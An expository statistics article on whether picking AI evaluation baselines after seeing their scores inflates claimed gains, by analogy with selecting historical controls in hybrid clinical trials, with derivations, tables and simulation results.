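# Choosing AI Evaluation Baselines After Seeing Their Scores: Does It Inflate Claimed Gains, as It Does with Historical Controls in Hybrid Trials?

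## Controls, baselines and choosing them after the results are in

A hybrid trial is a randomized clinical trial whose control group also includes patients from outside the trial, usually people who received a placebo or the standard treatment in earlier studies. Investigators can often see the results of those studies before deciding which ones to use. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, give a small example of the problem this creates. Three earlier trials have control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which average 20%. Dropping the trial with the highest rate lowers the average to 17.5%. Suppose the new treatment's true response rate is 20%, so it is no better than the control. It would still have a lead of 2.5 percentage points over the selected historical controls before the trial enrolled any patients.

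Chiam and colleagues call it outcome-dependent selection when investigators include or exclude historical data, explicitly or implicitly, because of the results the data show. This can happen without bad faith, since there are often reasonable-looking grounds for leaving a study out, such as the age of its data, a different definition of the endpoint or a shift in the patient population. Those grounds become a problem when the investigators already know whether excluding the study will raise or lower the average.

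The same thing could happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a developer has run its old model three times on a coding benchmark, solving 22%, 24% and 26% of the tasks, and the new model solves 24%. The gain is zero against the average of the old runs, but 2 percentage points against the lowest. The developer may well have a plausible reason for preferring the lowest run, such as its use of the latest version of the test software. Chiam and colleagues studied only clinical trials, so applying their findings to model runs is an argument by analogy. How far it holds depends on what AI developers use as controls and why the scores of those controls vary.

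### Why trials borrow controls, and what a concurrent control protects against

Randomized trials are slow and expensive, and some are nearly impossible. *The Next Horizon of Drug Development* (Zou, Vigna and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for using outside data: the disease is rare, eligible patients are hard to find, no accepted treatment exists, or patients do not want to receive a control treatment they consider inadequate. Borrowed controls let investigators give the new drug to more of the patients they recruit. Chiam and colleagues re-analyze a trial of the drug secukinumab in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The trial had 24 patients on the drug and only six on placebo, and the original investigators added placebo data from eight earlier trials.

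Those data are historical controls, collected earlier in other studies. The six placebo patients are concurrent controls. They entered the same trial as the treated patients, over the same period and under the same rules, and were assigned to placebo at random. Other factors that affect the outcome, such as disease severity and the quality of general care, should therefore affect both groups about equally.

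Ventz, Khozin and colleagues (2022), in *The design and evaluation of hybrid controlled trials that leverage external data*, simulated what happens without that protection. Their trials tested a treatment with no effect, and the external dataset lacked one patient characteristic that influenced the outcome. In one scenario, the response rate to the standard treatment was 46% among external patients and 66% among trial patients. Of the trials that relied on external controls alone, 71% found a false benefit. When the external response rate was 30% instead, more than 99% did. Fully randomized trials found a false benefit at the intended rate of 5%. Hybrid trials did so 5% to 8% of the time, because their analysis compared the trial's own controls with the external ones before relying on the external data. Conversely, when external patients did better than the trial's own, externally controlled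 trials detected an effective treatment only 12% of the time, compared with at least 53% for the other two designs.

A similar gap can develop over time. Platform trials test several treatments under one protocol and add new ones along the way, so some control patients enrolled before a given treatment was added. These patients typically met the same entry criteria as the later ones, but they can still bias the estimated treatment effect, according to *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*. *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* adds that usually only very large trials can detect such differences over time.

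In all these cases, the problem is a real difference between groups of patients, and nobody picked the external data for its results. Picking data for its results, or outcome-dependent selection, is a separate problem that arises even when the patients are perfectly comparable.

### Bias, type I error rate and exchangeability

In the setting that Chiam and colleagues use, the true effect of a treatment is the response rate under treatment minus the response rate under control, $\pi_t - \pi_c$. Bias is the average difference between the estimated effect and the true effect over many repetitions of the whole procedure. A single estimate can be wrong by chance even if the procedure is unbiased. The procedure in the three-trial example is biased because investigators who always drop the highest trial repeatedly err in the same direction.

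The type I error rate is how often investigators declare an improvement when there is none. They normally set a target for it in advance, and Chiam and colleagues aim for 2.5%. Bias in favor of the treatment pushes the actual rate above the target, and it reached about 6% in one of their simulated settings.

Historical and current controls are exchangeable if their true response rates come from the same distribution. The rates can differ, but knowing which study a result came from doesn't help predict whether it will be high or low. In the simulations, each trial's log-odds of response is a common value plus its own random deviation, and the controls are exchangeable if the new trial's deviation comes from the same distribution as the others.

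Selecting historical controls by their results destroys this property. Suppose the true response rate was 0.20 in all three earlier trials, and the observed rates of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 differed only by chance. The full set is exchangeable with the next control group. If the investigators drop the highest trial, the remaining two average 0.175, but the next control group will still respond at 0.20 on average. Statistical methods that discount historical controls when they disagree with current ones only partly help because, as Chiam and colleagues point out, they cannot recover studies that were left out beforehand.

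### What serves as the control in AI evaluation

AI developers report progress as the difference between a new system's score and a baseline's. The baseline may be a previous version of the same model, a run of the old training method, or a rival's published score. A published score is much like a historical control, because somebody else measured it earlier, possibly with different prompts and software.

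The test itself may have changed in the meantime. An updated version of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line, came out in May 2026 with 28 altered tasks. Some of the old tasks had failed because software they depended on had changed, or because their instructions were wrong. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 pairings of model and agent software (the program that lets a model issue commands and read the results) on the old and new versions. Most pairings scored higher on the new one, and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code gained 12.1 points. A developer who compared a new model's score on the new version with an old model's score on the old version could mistake much of that increase for an improvement in the model.

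The AI equivalent of a concurrent control is to rerun the old model alongside the new one, on the same questions and with the same set-up. In one respect this is easier than in medicine. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a language model can answer the same question any number of times, whereas nobody can undo a medical treatment to get a second independent result from the same patient. But rerunning the old model is expensive, at least for long tasks, and a developer may not have access to a rival's system.

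### Why scores vary

Researchers can pick a low-scoring run as the baseline only if the model's scores vary between runs. In practice, they vary for several reasons.

One source of variation is the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, which controlled some of the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured and spent several weeks interpreting. Three runs are too few to describe the distribution, but the pattern looks more like an occasional bad run than an even scatter. The seed can also change safety scores. In the most extreme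 case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model given identical additional training had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Scores vary even within one training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a range of 1.7 points on a science benchmark among the last 30 saved copies of a one-billion-parameter model.

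A finished model also gives different answers on different occasions, because it normally samples its words at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve configurations of model, agent software and sampling setting ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9%, with runs from 21.4% to 26.4%, so the invented case above may slightly understate the spread. Setting the sampling randomness to zero did not remove the spread, because small numerical differences remain in the software that runs the model, and over a long task these can lead the model to take different steps.

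The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. In Wang's example, a model has an even chance of success on each of 100 questions drawn from a larger pool. Its score has a standard deviation of 5 points from the draw alone, so a lead of 2 points means little. Part of this uncertainty cancels out when both models are tested on the same questions. Wang likens using different questions to comparing one student's result on this year's exam with another's on last year's, which may have been easier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for statistical significance if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated, and by about 8 if it compares them question by question. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

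Finally, scores depend on the set-up, including the wording of prompts, the limit on answer length, the program that extracts the answer and even the hardware. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) moved the same model between computing clusters and saw its accuracy on a 30-question mathematics test change by up to 8 points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous allowances of computing resources, with the same model, agent software and tasks. Anthropic's engineers advise skepticism about leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match. Repeating the test does not remove this kind of variation, because a model that runs out of memory on a task will tend to do so every time.

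### Three choices after seeing the scores

A developer who already has the scores can influence the reported gain at three points. One is the choice of baseline, where the developer can compare the new score with a lower one, as in the invented case.

The developer can also choose which run of the new system to report. Testing several versions and reporting only the highest score is called best-of-N selection. Suppose the new model in the invented case also had three runs, which also scored 22%, 24% and 26%. Its best run beats the old model's worst by 4 points, although the two models perform identically. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of machine-learning errors across 2,047 datasets, reports that keeping the best of ten seeds inflates the new system's AUC by 0.016 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The inflation shrinks as datasets grow and practically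 disappears at about 5,000 examples, far more than many AI benchmarks contain.

The developer may also choose which benchmarks to report, leaving every score untouched but omitting the tests on which the new model gained least. An incomplete set of results is not proof of this. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of difficulties with infrastructure. An omission matters here if the results influenced it, but an outsider can seldom tell whether they did. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), which examines how researchers test methods for choosing input variables, notes that a poor choice of baselines can make a new method look better than it is, but that it is hard to call any particular choice unethical because there is always a rationale for discarding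 one baseline or including another. Chiam and colleagues say much the same of excluded trials.

### Weak baselines without selection

A baseline can score low even if nobody selected it for its low score. It may be a weak baseline, which scores below its potential because somebody tuned, prompted or ran it poorly. Hochlehnert and colleagues show that models trained to follow instructions lose accuracy if the evaluator omits the prompt format they were trained with, and that a tight limit on answer length cuts off their reasoning before they reach an answer. An evaluator who sets up the new model carefully but runs the old one on default settings can find a gain without comparing two candidate baselines.

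Published gains that disappear on re-testing are therefore hard to diagnose. The developers of Open-RS, a family of small mathematics models, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Open-RS1 and the model it was built from under the same set-up, the two averaged 28.9% and 28.7% on the 30-question test, with standard deviations of about 5 points. A lucky run of the new model, mismatched set-ups or a baseline chosen after its score was known could each have produced the reported gains.

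A baseline can also be low by chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) fixed its starting run in advance, and on one task that run happened to be the weakest of four candidates, so the gains over it may be too large. The procedure is still unbiased, because a run fixed in advance is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, and the comparison between the two methods under test was unaffected.

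Running the baseline again, after the selection has been made, helps to distinguish these cases. If the developer in the invented case re-runs the old model, the expected score is 24%, and the 2-point gain over the lowest run tends to vanish. A badly prompted baseline will stay low until somebody fixes the prompt. A re-run can't detect luck in training, however. The Greek model that scored 68.7 would score about the same on a second evaluation because its bad luck is in its weights. Only training the model again with new seeds would show that 68.7 was low by chance.

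## How picking one baseline out of several creates or hides a gain

Suppose a developer runs an old model $k$ times on a benchmark. Each score is the model's true score $\mu$, its average over unlimited runs, plus random noise with standard deviation $s$. The developer then runs a new model once, and this model has the same true score and the same noise. The reported gain depends on which old run the developer uses as the baseline.

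Statisticians call the general problem the winner's curse. An analyst who picks the most extreme of several estimates and judges its size from the same data will usually exaggerate it. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) gives a formal version, in which an analyst tests only the most extreme of several independent observations. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) includes models with the best benchmark performance among its examples. With baselines, the lowest score produces the largest apparent gain, so the same mathematics applies with the sign reversed.

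### The lowest of several equal runs

The lower score of two runs equals their average minus half the distance between them. Neither run is biased on its own, so their average matches the true score in the long run. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the distance between two independent scores averages $1.13s$, so the lower one falls $0.56s$ below the true score on average.

For more runs, measure each score in units of $s$ from $\mu$. All $k$ scores lie above a value $x$ with probability $[1-\Phi(x)]^k$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The average of the lowest score is then $\mu - c(k)s$, with

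$$c(k) = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx .$$

The formula is for the highest score, which by symmetry is on average as far above $\mu$ as the lowest is below it. Any of the $k$ runs can be the highest, $\varphi(x)$ is the normal density at its value $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the probability that all the others are lower. The factor $c(k)$ is 0.56 for two runs, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. It then grows slowly, reaching about 2.5 for a hundred runs and 3.2 for a thousand.

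The new model scores $\mu$ on average, so the whole shortfall appears as a gain of $c(k)s$. The ten runs of Qwen3-32B on SWE-Bench-Verified, described earlier, spanned 5 points. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about $3.1s$ on average, so $s$ would be about 1.6 points. With that much noise, comparing an equally good new model with the lowest of four old runs would produce an average false gain of about 1.7 points. With the lowest of eight, the average false gain would be about 2.3 points.

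The error has the same direction even when scores are not normally distributed. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers several equally good models scored on a shared validation set, and notes that the expected inflation from choosing the best is never negative. The size of the error varies with the distribution. If most training runs score close together but one occasionally scores far lower, as the three Greek-language runs suggest, the lowest run can fall much further below the average than the highest rises above it.

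Leaving out the highest score lowers a baseline less than keeping only the lowest. When a developer drops the highest of $k$ runs and averages the rest, the average falls by $c(k)s/(k-1)$, because the dropped run's excess is spread over the remaining $k-1$ runs. The drop is $0.42s$ for three runs and $0.20s$ for eight. Averaging the lowest four of eight runs lowers the baseline by $0.73s$, about half as much as using only the lowest run.

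### How often the false gain looks significant

The developer might use a one-sided test with a 2.5% type I error rate. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the developer would claim an improvement when the new model leads by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s$, or $2.77s$. If the developer chose the baseline in advance, an equally good new model would pass this test 2.5% of the time.

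If the developer picks the lowest of $k$ runs, the new model passes whenever it leads at least one of them by $2.77s$. Were these $k$ comparisons independent, the error rate would be $1-0.975^k$, or 9.6% for four runs and 18.3% for eight. But they all use the same new score, and a lucky new score raises every lead at once. The successes therefore tend to come together, which makes it less likely that at least one occurs. Taking the new score to be $\mu + zs$ and averaging over its possible values $z$ gives

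$$\text{type I error rate} = 1-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,\Phi(2.77-z)^k\,dz .$$

| Old runs to choose from | Average false gain over the lowest | Type I error rate of a nominal 2.5% test |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 s | 4.5% |
| 4 | 1.03 s | 7.8% |
| 8 | 1.42 s | 12.5% |

The error rates do not depend on $s$. A longer benchmark shrinks the false gain, but it also shrinks the lead that the test requires.

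*A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (Dunnett, 1955) gives a method for testing several treatments against one control. Dunnett corrected an earlier author who had treated the comparisons as independent even though they share the control. When all groups are the same size, any two comparisons have a correlation of 1/2. A developer instead compares one new model with several baselines, but these comparisons share the new model's score, so the correlation is again 1/2 and Dunnett's tables apply. To keep the overall error rate at 5% in a one-sided test with large samples, the lead the new model needs over a baseline rises from 1.64 standard errors for one comparison to 2.16 for four and 2.38 for eight.

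Choosing a baseline after looking at all the results requires as strict a cutoff as testing against every baseline, even if the developer then runs only one test. Dunnett's paper also covers a rule by the statistician Edward Paulson, under which the experimenter picks the treatment with the highest mean and tests only that one against the control. This rule needs exactly the same cutoffs as testing every treatment against the control.

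One of Dunnett's examples shows how much the correction reduces the gain an experimenter can claim. Fabric made by a standard method had an average breaking strength of 50 pounds, and the best of three new processes reached 61. With the cutoff for three comparisons, the experimenter can claim an advantage of at least 2 pounds. The cutoff for a single comparison would have raised that minimum to more than 4 pounds.

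### Corrections that need the whole candidate pool

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes another correction for inference after selection. It tests only the winner and rejects the null hypothesis when the smallest p-value is less than the chosen error rate times the next smallest. This is roughly the same as dividing the error rate by the number of candidates. With eight baselines and a target error rate of 2.5%, the selected comparison would need a p-value of about 0.3%. Dunnett's cutoffs are slightly less strict because they account for the shared score.

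Estimating the size of the gain is harder. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a method by Andrews and colleagues that starts from the distribution of an estimate given that it won. This is a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's estimate, since anything lower would have lost. The method uses it to compute a corrected estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. It works poorly when the leading candidates are close together, as they are when a developer runs one model eight times. Its confidence intervals can then become infinitely long. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) cites a proof that their expected length is infinite.

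Andrews and colleagues therefore also proposed a hybrid method (unrelated to hybrid trials), which combines the conditional interval with a wide one that holds for all candidates at once. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid interval is correct on average over all possible winners, but no longer for each particular winner.

All these corrections require information about the baselines that weren't chosen. Readers who see one baseline score in a release report cannot tell whether it was the only run or the lowest of eight, so they cannot apply the corrections. Re-running the chosen baseline avoids this problem because the developer uses the old score to choose the baseline and the new score to measure the gain, and doesn't need to know how many candidates there were.

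### Comparing with the highest score, or a random one

Many papers compare a new system with the state of the art, meaning the highest score anyone has reported. This reverses the bias. If $k$ earlier systems are equally good, the highest score is on average $c(k)s$ above their true level, so an equally good new system appears worse. With eight earlier scores, the new system must be truly better by $1.42s$ to match the highest score on average. A nominal 2.5% test would declare a false improvement only about 0.01% of the time, but it would also miss many real ones.

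Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, show how large this effect can become in public competitions. In a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin, one entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent entrants does so is 18%. In a more realistic case, 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 3,000 examples. The highest score averages 91.73%. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, enough for a significant advantage over any single rival, reaches 91.73% only 10% of the time.

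The bias also appears in real competitions. In a 2024 contest to predict obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test examples, the winning accuracy was 91.16%. Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best classifier's true accuracy was nearer 90.5%, though that figure depends on their statistical model, since nobody knows the true accuracies. A familiar consequence of the bias is that winning systems tend to do worse on new data.

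Choosing a baseline at random creates no bias in either direction. The 2.5% test keeps its intended error rate, because a randomly chosen run is no more likely to score low by chance than one fixed in advance. It still wastes data, because averaging all $k$ runs would give a more precise baseline.

If a developer reports the best of $N$ equally good new versions, the new score is too high by $c(N)s$ on average. This error and the baseline's error cancel on average if the baseline is the highest of $N$ earlier scores, but add up if it is the lowest. In the invented case with three old and three new runs, using the lowest old score would give an expected false gain of $1.7s$.

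### When the baselines really differ

So far all the baselines have been equally good. Earlier versions of a model usually are not, and neither are runs trained with different seeds. Let their true scores vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $t$, in addition to the noise $s$ in each measurement. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, and the lowest of $k$ falls short of $\mu$ by

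$$c(k)\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$$

on average. Part of this is bad luck in the measurement, and part is a real weakness of the selected baseline. When both kinds of variation are normal, noise accounts for a share $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$ of the shortfall. A fresh re-run draws new noise with an average of zero, so it removes that share and leaves the rest.

When $s=t=1$ and $k=8$, the selected baseline scores 2.01 points below $\mu$ on average, and about 1.01 points below after a re-run. The table gives both gaps for other values of $t$, with $s=1$ and $k=8$.

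| Real spread between baselines, t | Average shortfall of the lowest | Removed by a re-run | Left after the re-run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 2.55 |

The remaining gap can mislead readers, depending on what the developer claims. If the developer writes that the new model beats version 3 by one point, and version 3 really is one point worse, the claim is true regardless of how the developer chose version 3. But if the developer writes that the new model improves on the company's earlier models, readers will assume version 3 is typical of those models. The new model may be no better than the average earlier version, and re-running version 3 won't reveal that, however many times it is done.

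Significance tests don't solve this problem either. If a new model's true score equals the average of the earlier ones, with $s=t=1$ and $k=8$, a nominal 2.5% test that allows only for measurement noise will show a significant improvement about 28% of the time. Re-running the selected baseline lowers this to about 14%. In most of the remaining positive results, the new model really is better than that baseline, but it is no better than the earlier models on average. A longer benchmark makes this worse because it reduces $s$ but not $t$, so the test is more likely to detect that an unrepresentative baseline is truly weaker.

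*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) makes a similar split for business decisions, studying how far a chosen option falls short of its own estimate. Its published figures contained a simulation error, which *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) fixed. With three equally good options, the best-looking one falls short by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 if the true values lie one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 if they lie two apart, because real differences increasingly decide which option wins. The decision-maker picks the truly best option 33%, 73% and 92% of the time in the three cases. Likewise, when a developer chooses a low baseline, larger real differences mean that luck explains less of the gap and that the selected baseline is less typical.

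The highest baseline score can also reflect both luck and a real advantage. Someone who claims a new state of the art is claiming to beat the best existing system, so the comparison should include that system's real advantage. Only the luck is unfair to the new system, and re-running the baseline removes it on average. The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, also involves both noise and real differences.

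### How much weight the selected baseline carries

In a hybrid trial, the selected historical controls are only part of the control group. Suppose they have weight $w$ in the control estimate and the concurrent controls have weight $1-w$. If the historical controls underestimate the true rate by $d$ on average and the concurrent controls are unbiased, the combined estimate is too low by $wd$ on average. The false gain is therefore $wd$, compared with $d$ if the selected controls were used alone.

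Suppose eight earlier trials each had 30 control patients and a true response rate of 20%. Chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points, so the lowest of the eight is on average about 10 points below the true rate. If the investigators pool that trial's 30 control patients with 30 concurrent controls, $w$ is one half and the false gain is about 5 points. With 250 concurrent controls, $w$ is 0.11 and the false gain is about 1 point. In simulations by Chiam and colleagues, the bias under the most aggressive selection rule also fell, from 3.0 points with 60 patients in the new trial to 0.8 points with 500.

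Many hybrid trials also discount historical controls that disagree with the concurrent ones. This somewhat limits the damage, because the most extreme selections are the easiest to notice. It works less well when the concurrent group is small, since a large difference could then be due to chance.

An AI developer who compares a new score with one old score has no concurrent baseline, so $w=1$. The full shortfall enters the reported gain, and the developer has no second measurement of the old model with which to detect it. Running the old model once more and averaging the two scores would reduce $w$ to one half. Using only the new run would reduce $w$ to zero for the part of the shortfall caused by noise.

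Patients in a concurrent control group come from the new trial's own population, whichever historical trials the investigators picked. But a re-run baseline is still the version the developer picked for its low score, and it keeps any real weakness. To get the same protection for a claim about earlier models in general, the developer would have to re-run all of them, or some chosen without regard to their scores.

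### Scoring both models on the same questions

When every model answers the same questions, some of the luck in which questions a benchmark contains cancels out. Any part of that luck that shifts all the runs' scores equally doesn't change which run scores lowest, so it doesn't add to the false gain.

For two models $A$ and $B$, Wang expresses the cancellation as

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

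The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for the models. Randomness in the answers does not contribute to it, because one model's lucky guess is unrelated to another's, so using the same questions does not reduce this answer noise. If the candidate baselines are repeated runs of one finished model on one set of questions, they differ only in answer noise. A developer who picks the lowest-scoring run is therefore selecting on noise that the shared questions do not cancel.

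Answer noise is often the larger part of what remains. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error to the difference between two models as the answers did. The ratio was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same saved model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. In these cases, averaging 36 answers per question instead of using one would cut each candidate run's answer noise to one sixth, and the false gain from picking the lowest-scoring run would fall to one sixth as well.

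Using the same questions lowers the type I error rate much less, because a test that accounts for the pairing also requires a smaller lead. Suppose the uncertainty from the questions is half that from the answers, which is at the upper end of what Wang found typical on MATH500. Picking the lowest of eight runs then gives an error rate of about 11% instead of 12.5%. The rate falls only because the test allows for some chance variation from the questions that the developer could not select on.

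The same reasoning explains a result of Møllersen and Holsbø. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, only the unshared part of their noise can make one of them extreme, and the shortfall or excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. They derived a correlation of 0.36 between models from data on how often image classifiers give the same output, which implies a factor of 0.8. In their simulation, the excess of the highest of 1,000 scores fell from 1.73 to 1.40 points, almost exactly as predicted. Scores from different question sets don't share this noise, so a developer choosing among published results on different versions of a benchmark has more noise to select on than one choosing among runs on a single version.

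When the baselines are different models, a re-run on the same questions can also fail to show that one model scored low because those questions exposed its weak spots. It will probably score low on them again, and only new questions would show how much of its low score was specific to this set. Giving every model the same questions also doesn't correct for a poor prompt or a tight time limit that affects only one of them.

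### When the trial result carries over

The calculations above apply equally to response rates and benchmark scores because both are noisy. But the finding of Chiam and colleagues holds in an AI comparison only if the developer's process met several conditions.

Picking a baseline biases the comparison only if the developer had more than one to choose from and the choice depended on scores. These need not be the reported scores. Chiam and colleagues note that knowing the results for a different but correlated endpoint is enough to introduce bias. In the normal model, if the score that guided the choice has a correlation of $r$ with the reported one, the false gain is $r\,c(k)s$. A developer who picks the worst of eight old training runs on one coding benchmark, then reports a comparison on another whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the first, would still show a false gain of about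 $0.7s$. A rule fixed before anyone saw the scores, such as always using the latest version, prevents this bias because the choice doesn't depend on the scores.

For the choice of baseline to affect the claimed gain, the candidates' observed scores must also differ, and the selected score must carry some weight in the comparison. If the developer chooses a baseline by its old score but reports only a fresh measurement, noise in the old score no longer contributes to the claimed gain, which then has to match whatever real difference remains. Trials have no direct equivalent of this remeasurement.

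The size of the effect carries over between AI evaluations and hybrid trials less readily than its direction. The figures of 7.8% and 12.5% assume that noise is independent, normal and equally large in every run, that the lowest score alone serves as the baseline, and that the new model played no part in the selection. Hybrid trials typically combine several historical studies with a concurrent group, so their error rates can differ considerably for the same number of candidates. Small historical trials, like short benchmarks, have noisier results, which leaves more noise to select on.

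Finally, the calculations cover a single choice among existing results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from adaptive reuse, in which a developer or an AI system designs each new candidate in response to earlier scores on the same test. The candidates then become fitted to the test questions, and the number of candidates is no longer enough to calculate the error rate.

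## Simulated hybrid trials with selected historical controls

In a hybrid trial, investigators often decide how much historical data to use only after comparing it with the concurrent controls. No simple formula gives the effect of this selection, so Chiam and colleagues simulated it. They posted a first version in October 2025 and published the final one in *Statistics in Medicine* in November 2026.

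### The simulated trials

Each run began with four or eight historical trials, which supplied only control patients. Trial $i$ had its own true response rate $\pi_i$, which followed the model

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}=\beta_0+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of a 20% response rate, $u_i$ is the trial's random deviation, and $\tau$ sets how much true response rates vary between trials (heterogeneity). The number of responders was then drawn from a binomial distribution with rate $\pi_i$. At the moderate setting, $\tau=0.3$, about two thirds of trials have true rates between 16% and 25%. In a trial with 30 control patients, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so most of the spread between observed rates is noise.

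The new trial's control group followed the same model, so it was exchangeable with the historical controls. In half of the simulations, the treatment had no effect. In the others, it raised the response rate from 20% to 40%. The main case had eight historical trials of 30 patients each, moderate heterogeneity, and 60 new patients split equally between treatment and control.

Chiam and colleagues simulated each combination of scenario and design 10,000 times, drawing new historical and current data each time, so their results average over chance variation in both. With that many runs, an estimated error rate of 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points.

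### The selection rules

Two of the five selection rules did not depend on the historical trials' results. Full selection used every trial, and random selection dropped one at random. Of the three that did depend on the results, drop-the-best removed the trial with the highest control response rate, and threshold selection kept only trials with an observed rate of 20% or less.

Optimal power selection, the most elaborate rule, searched all 255 non-empty subsets of the eight historical trials for the one that gave the new trial the best chance of success, assuming true response rates of 40% on treatment and 20% on control. If no subset improved on the new trial alone, it selected none. Chiam and colleagues also included an analysis without historical data as a benchmark. Under every rule, investigators selected the historical trials before they had any results from the new trial.

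### Test-then-pool

The first analysis is called test-then-pool. Investigators merge the selected historical controls into one group and use Fisher's exact test, which works in small samples, to compare its response rate with that of the concurrent controls. If the difference is significant at the 10% level, they discard the historical data. Otherwise they pool the historical and concurrent controls, giving every patient equal weight. Either way, they then compare treatment with control in a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

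*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* notes that investigators can set the level of the first test to reflect how similar they expect the controls to be. But in a small trial, the test can easily miss a real difference. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, give an example in which a trial of 40 children borrows results on the same treatment from 40 adults, 12 of whom (30%) responded. They set the level of the first test at 20%, which discards the adult data more readily than a level of 10% would. Investigators would still pool the two groups if anywhere from 7 to 18 children (17.5% to 45%) responded.

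### The robust meta-analytic-predictive prior

The second analysis is Bayesian, so it needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what investigators believe about the new trial's control response rate before they see its data. They fit the model above to the selected historical trials to estimate the average rate and the heterogeneity, then use these estimates to predict the control rate in a new trial. This predictive distribution is called the meta-analytic-predictive prior, and it is wider when there are few historical trials or their response rates differ more.

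To protect against a poor match, investigators mix this prior with a vague one, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The result is the robust prior. Chiam and colleagues gave the vague part a weight $w_R$ of 10%. After the concurrent controls' results arrive, that weight changes to

$$\tilde w_R=\frac{w_R\,m_0}{w_R\,m_0+(1-w_R)\,m_H},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_H$ are the probabilities of the observed number of responders under the vague and the historical part.

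Suppose the historical part contains as much information as 40 patients, 8 of whom (20%) responded. If 6 of 30 concurrent controls respond, also 20%, the vague part's weight falls from 10% to about 3%. If 12 respond (40%, twice the historical rate), it rises only to 16%. If 15 respond (50%), it rises to 57%.

Investigators declare success if, given all the data, the treatment has more than a 97.5% probability of being better than the control. If selection leaves only one historical trial, they cannot estimate heterogeneity. In that case, according to the preprint's supplement, Chiam and colleagues built the historical part directly from that trial's results and again mixed it with the vague prior.

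### Results in the main case

The table gives the results with the robust prior. Power is the chance of declaring success when the treatment works. Bias and typical error (root mean square error), both in percentage points, are also for a treatment that works. The last column gives the number of concurrent control patients that would provide as much information as the selected historical data.

| Selection rule | Type I error rate | Power | Bias | Typical error | Historical data worth |
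|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate analysis | 2.20% | 39.1% | −1.17 | 11.09 | none |
| Full | 2.63% | 52.8% | 0.38 | 10.28 | 40 patients |
| Random | 2.60% | 52.2% | 0.37 | 10.31 | 36 patients |
| Drop-the-best | 3.48% | 56.8% | 1.21 | 10.36 | 45 patients |
| Threshold | 5.26% | 61.4% | 2.73 | 10.76 | 36 patients |
| Optimal power | 6.18% | 60.3% | 2.98 | 11.02 | 27 patients |

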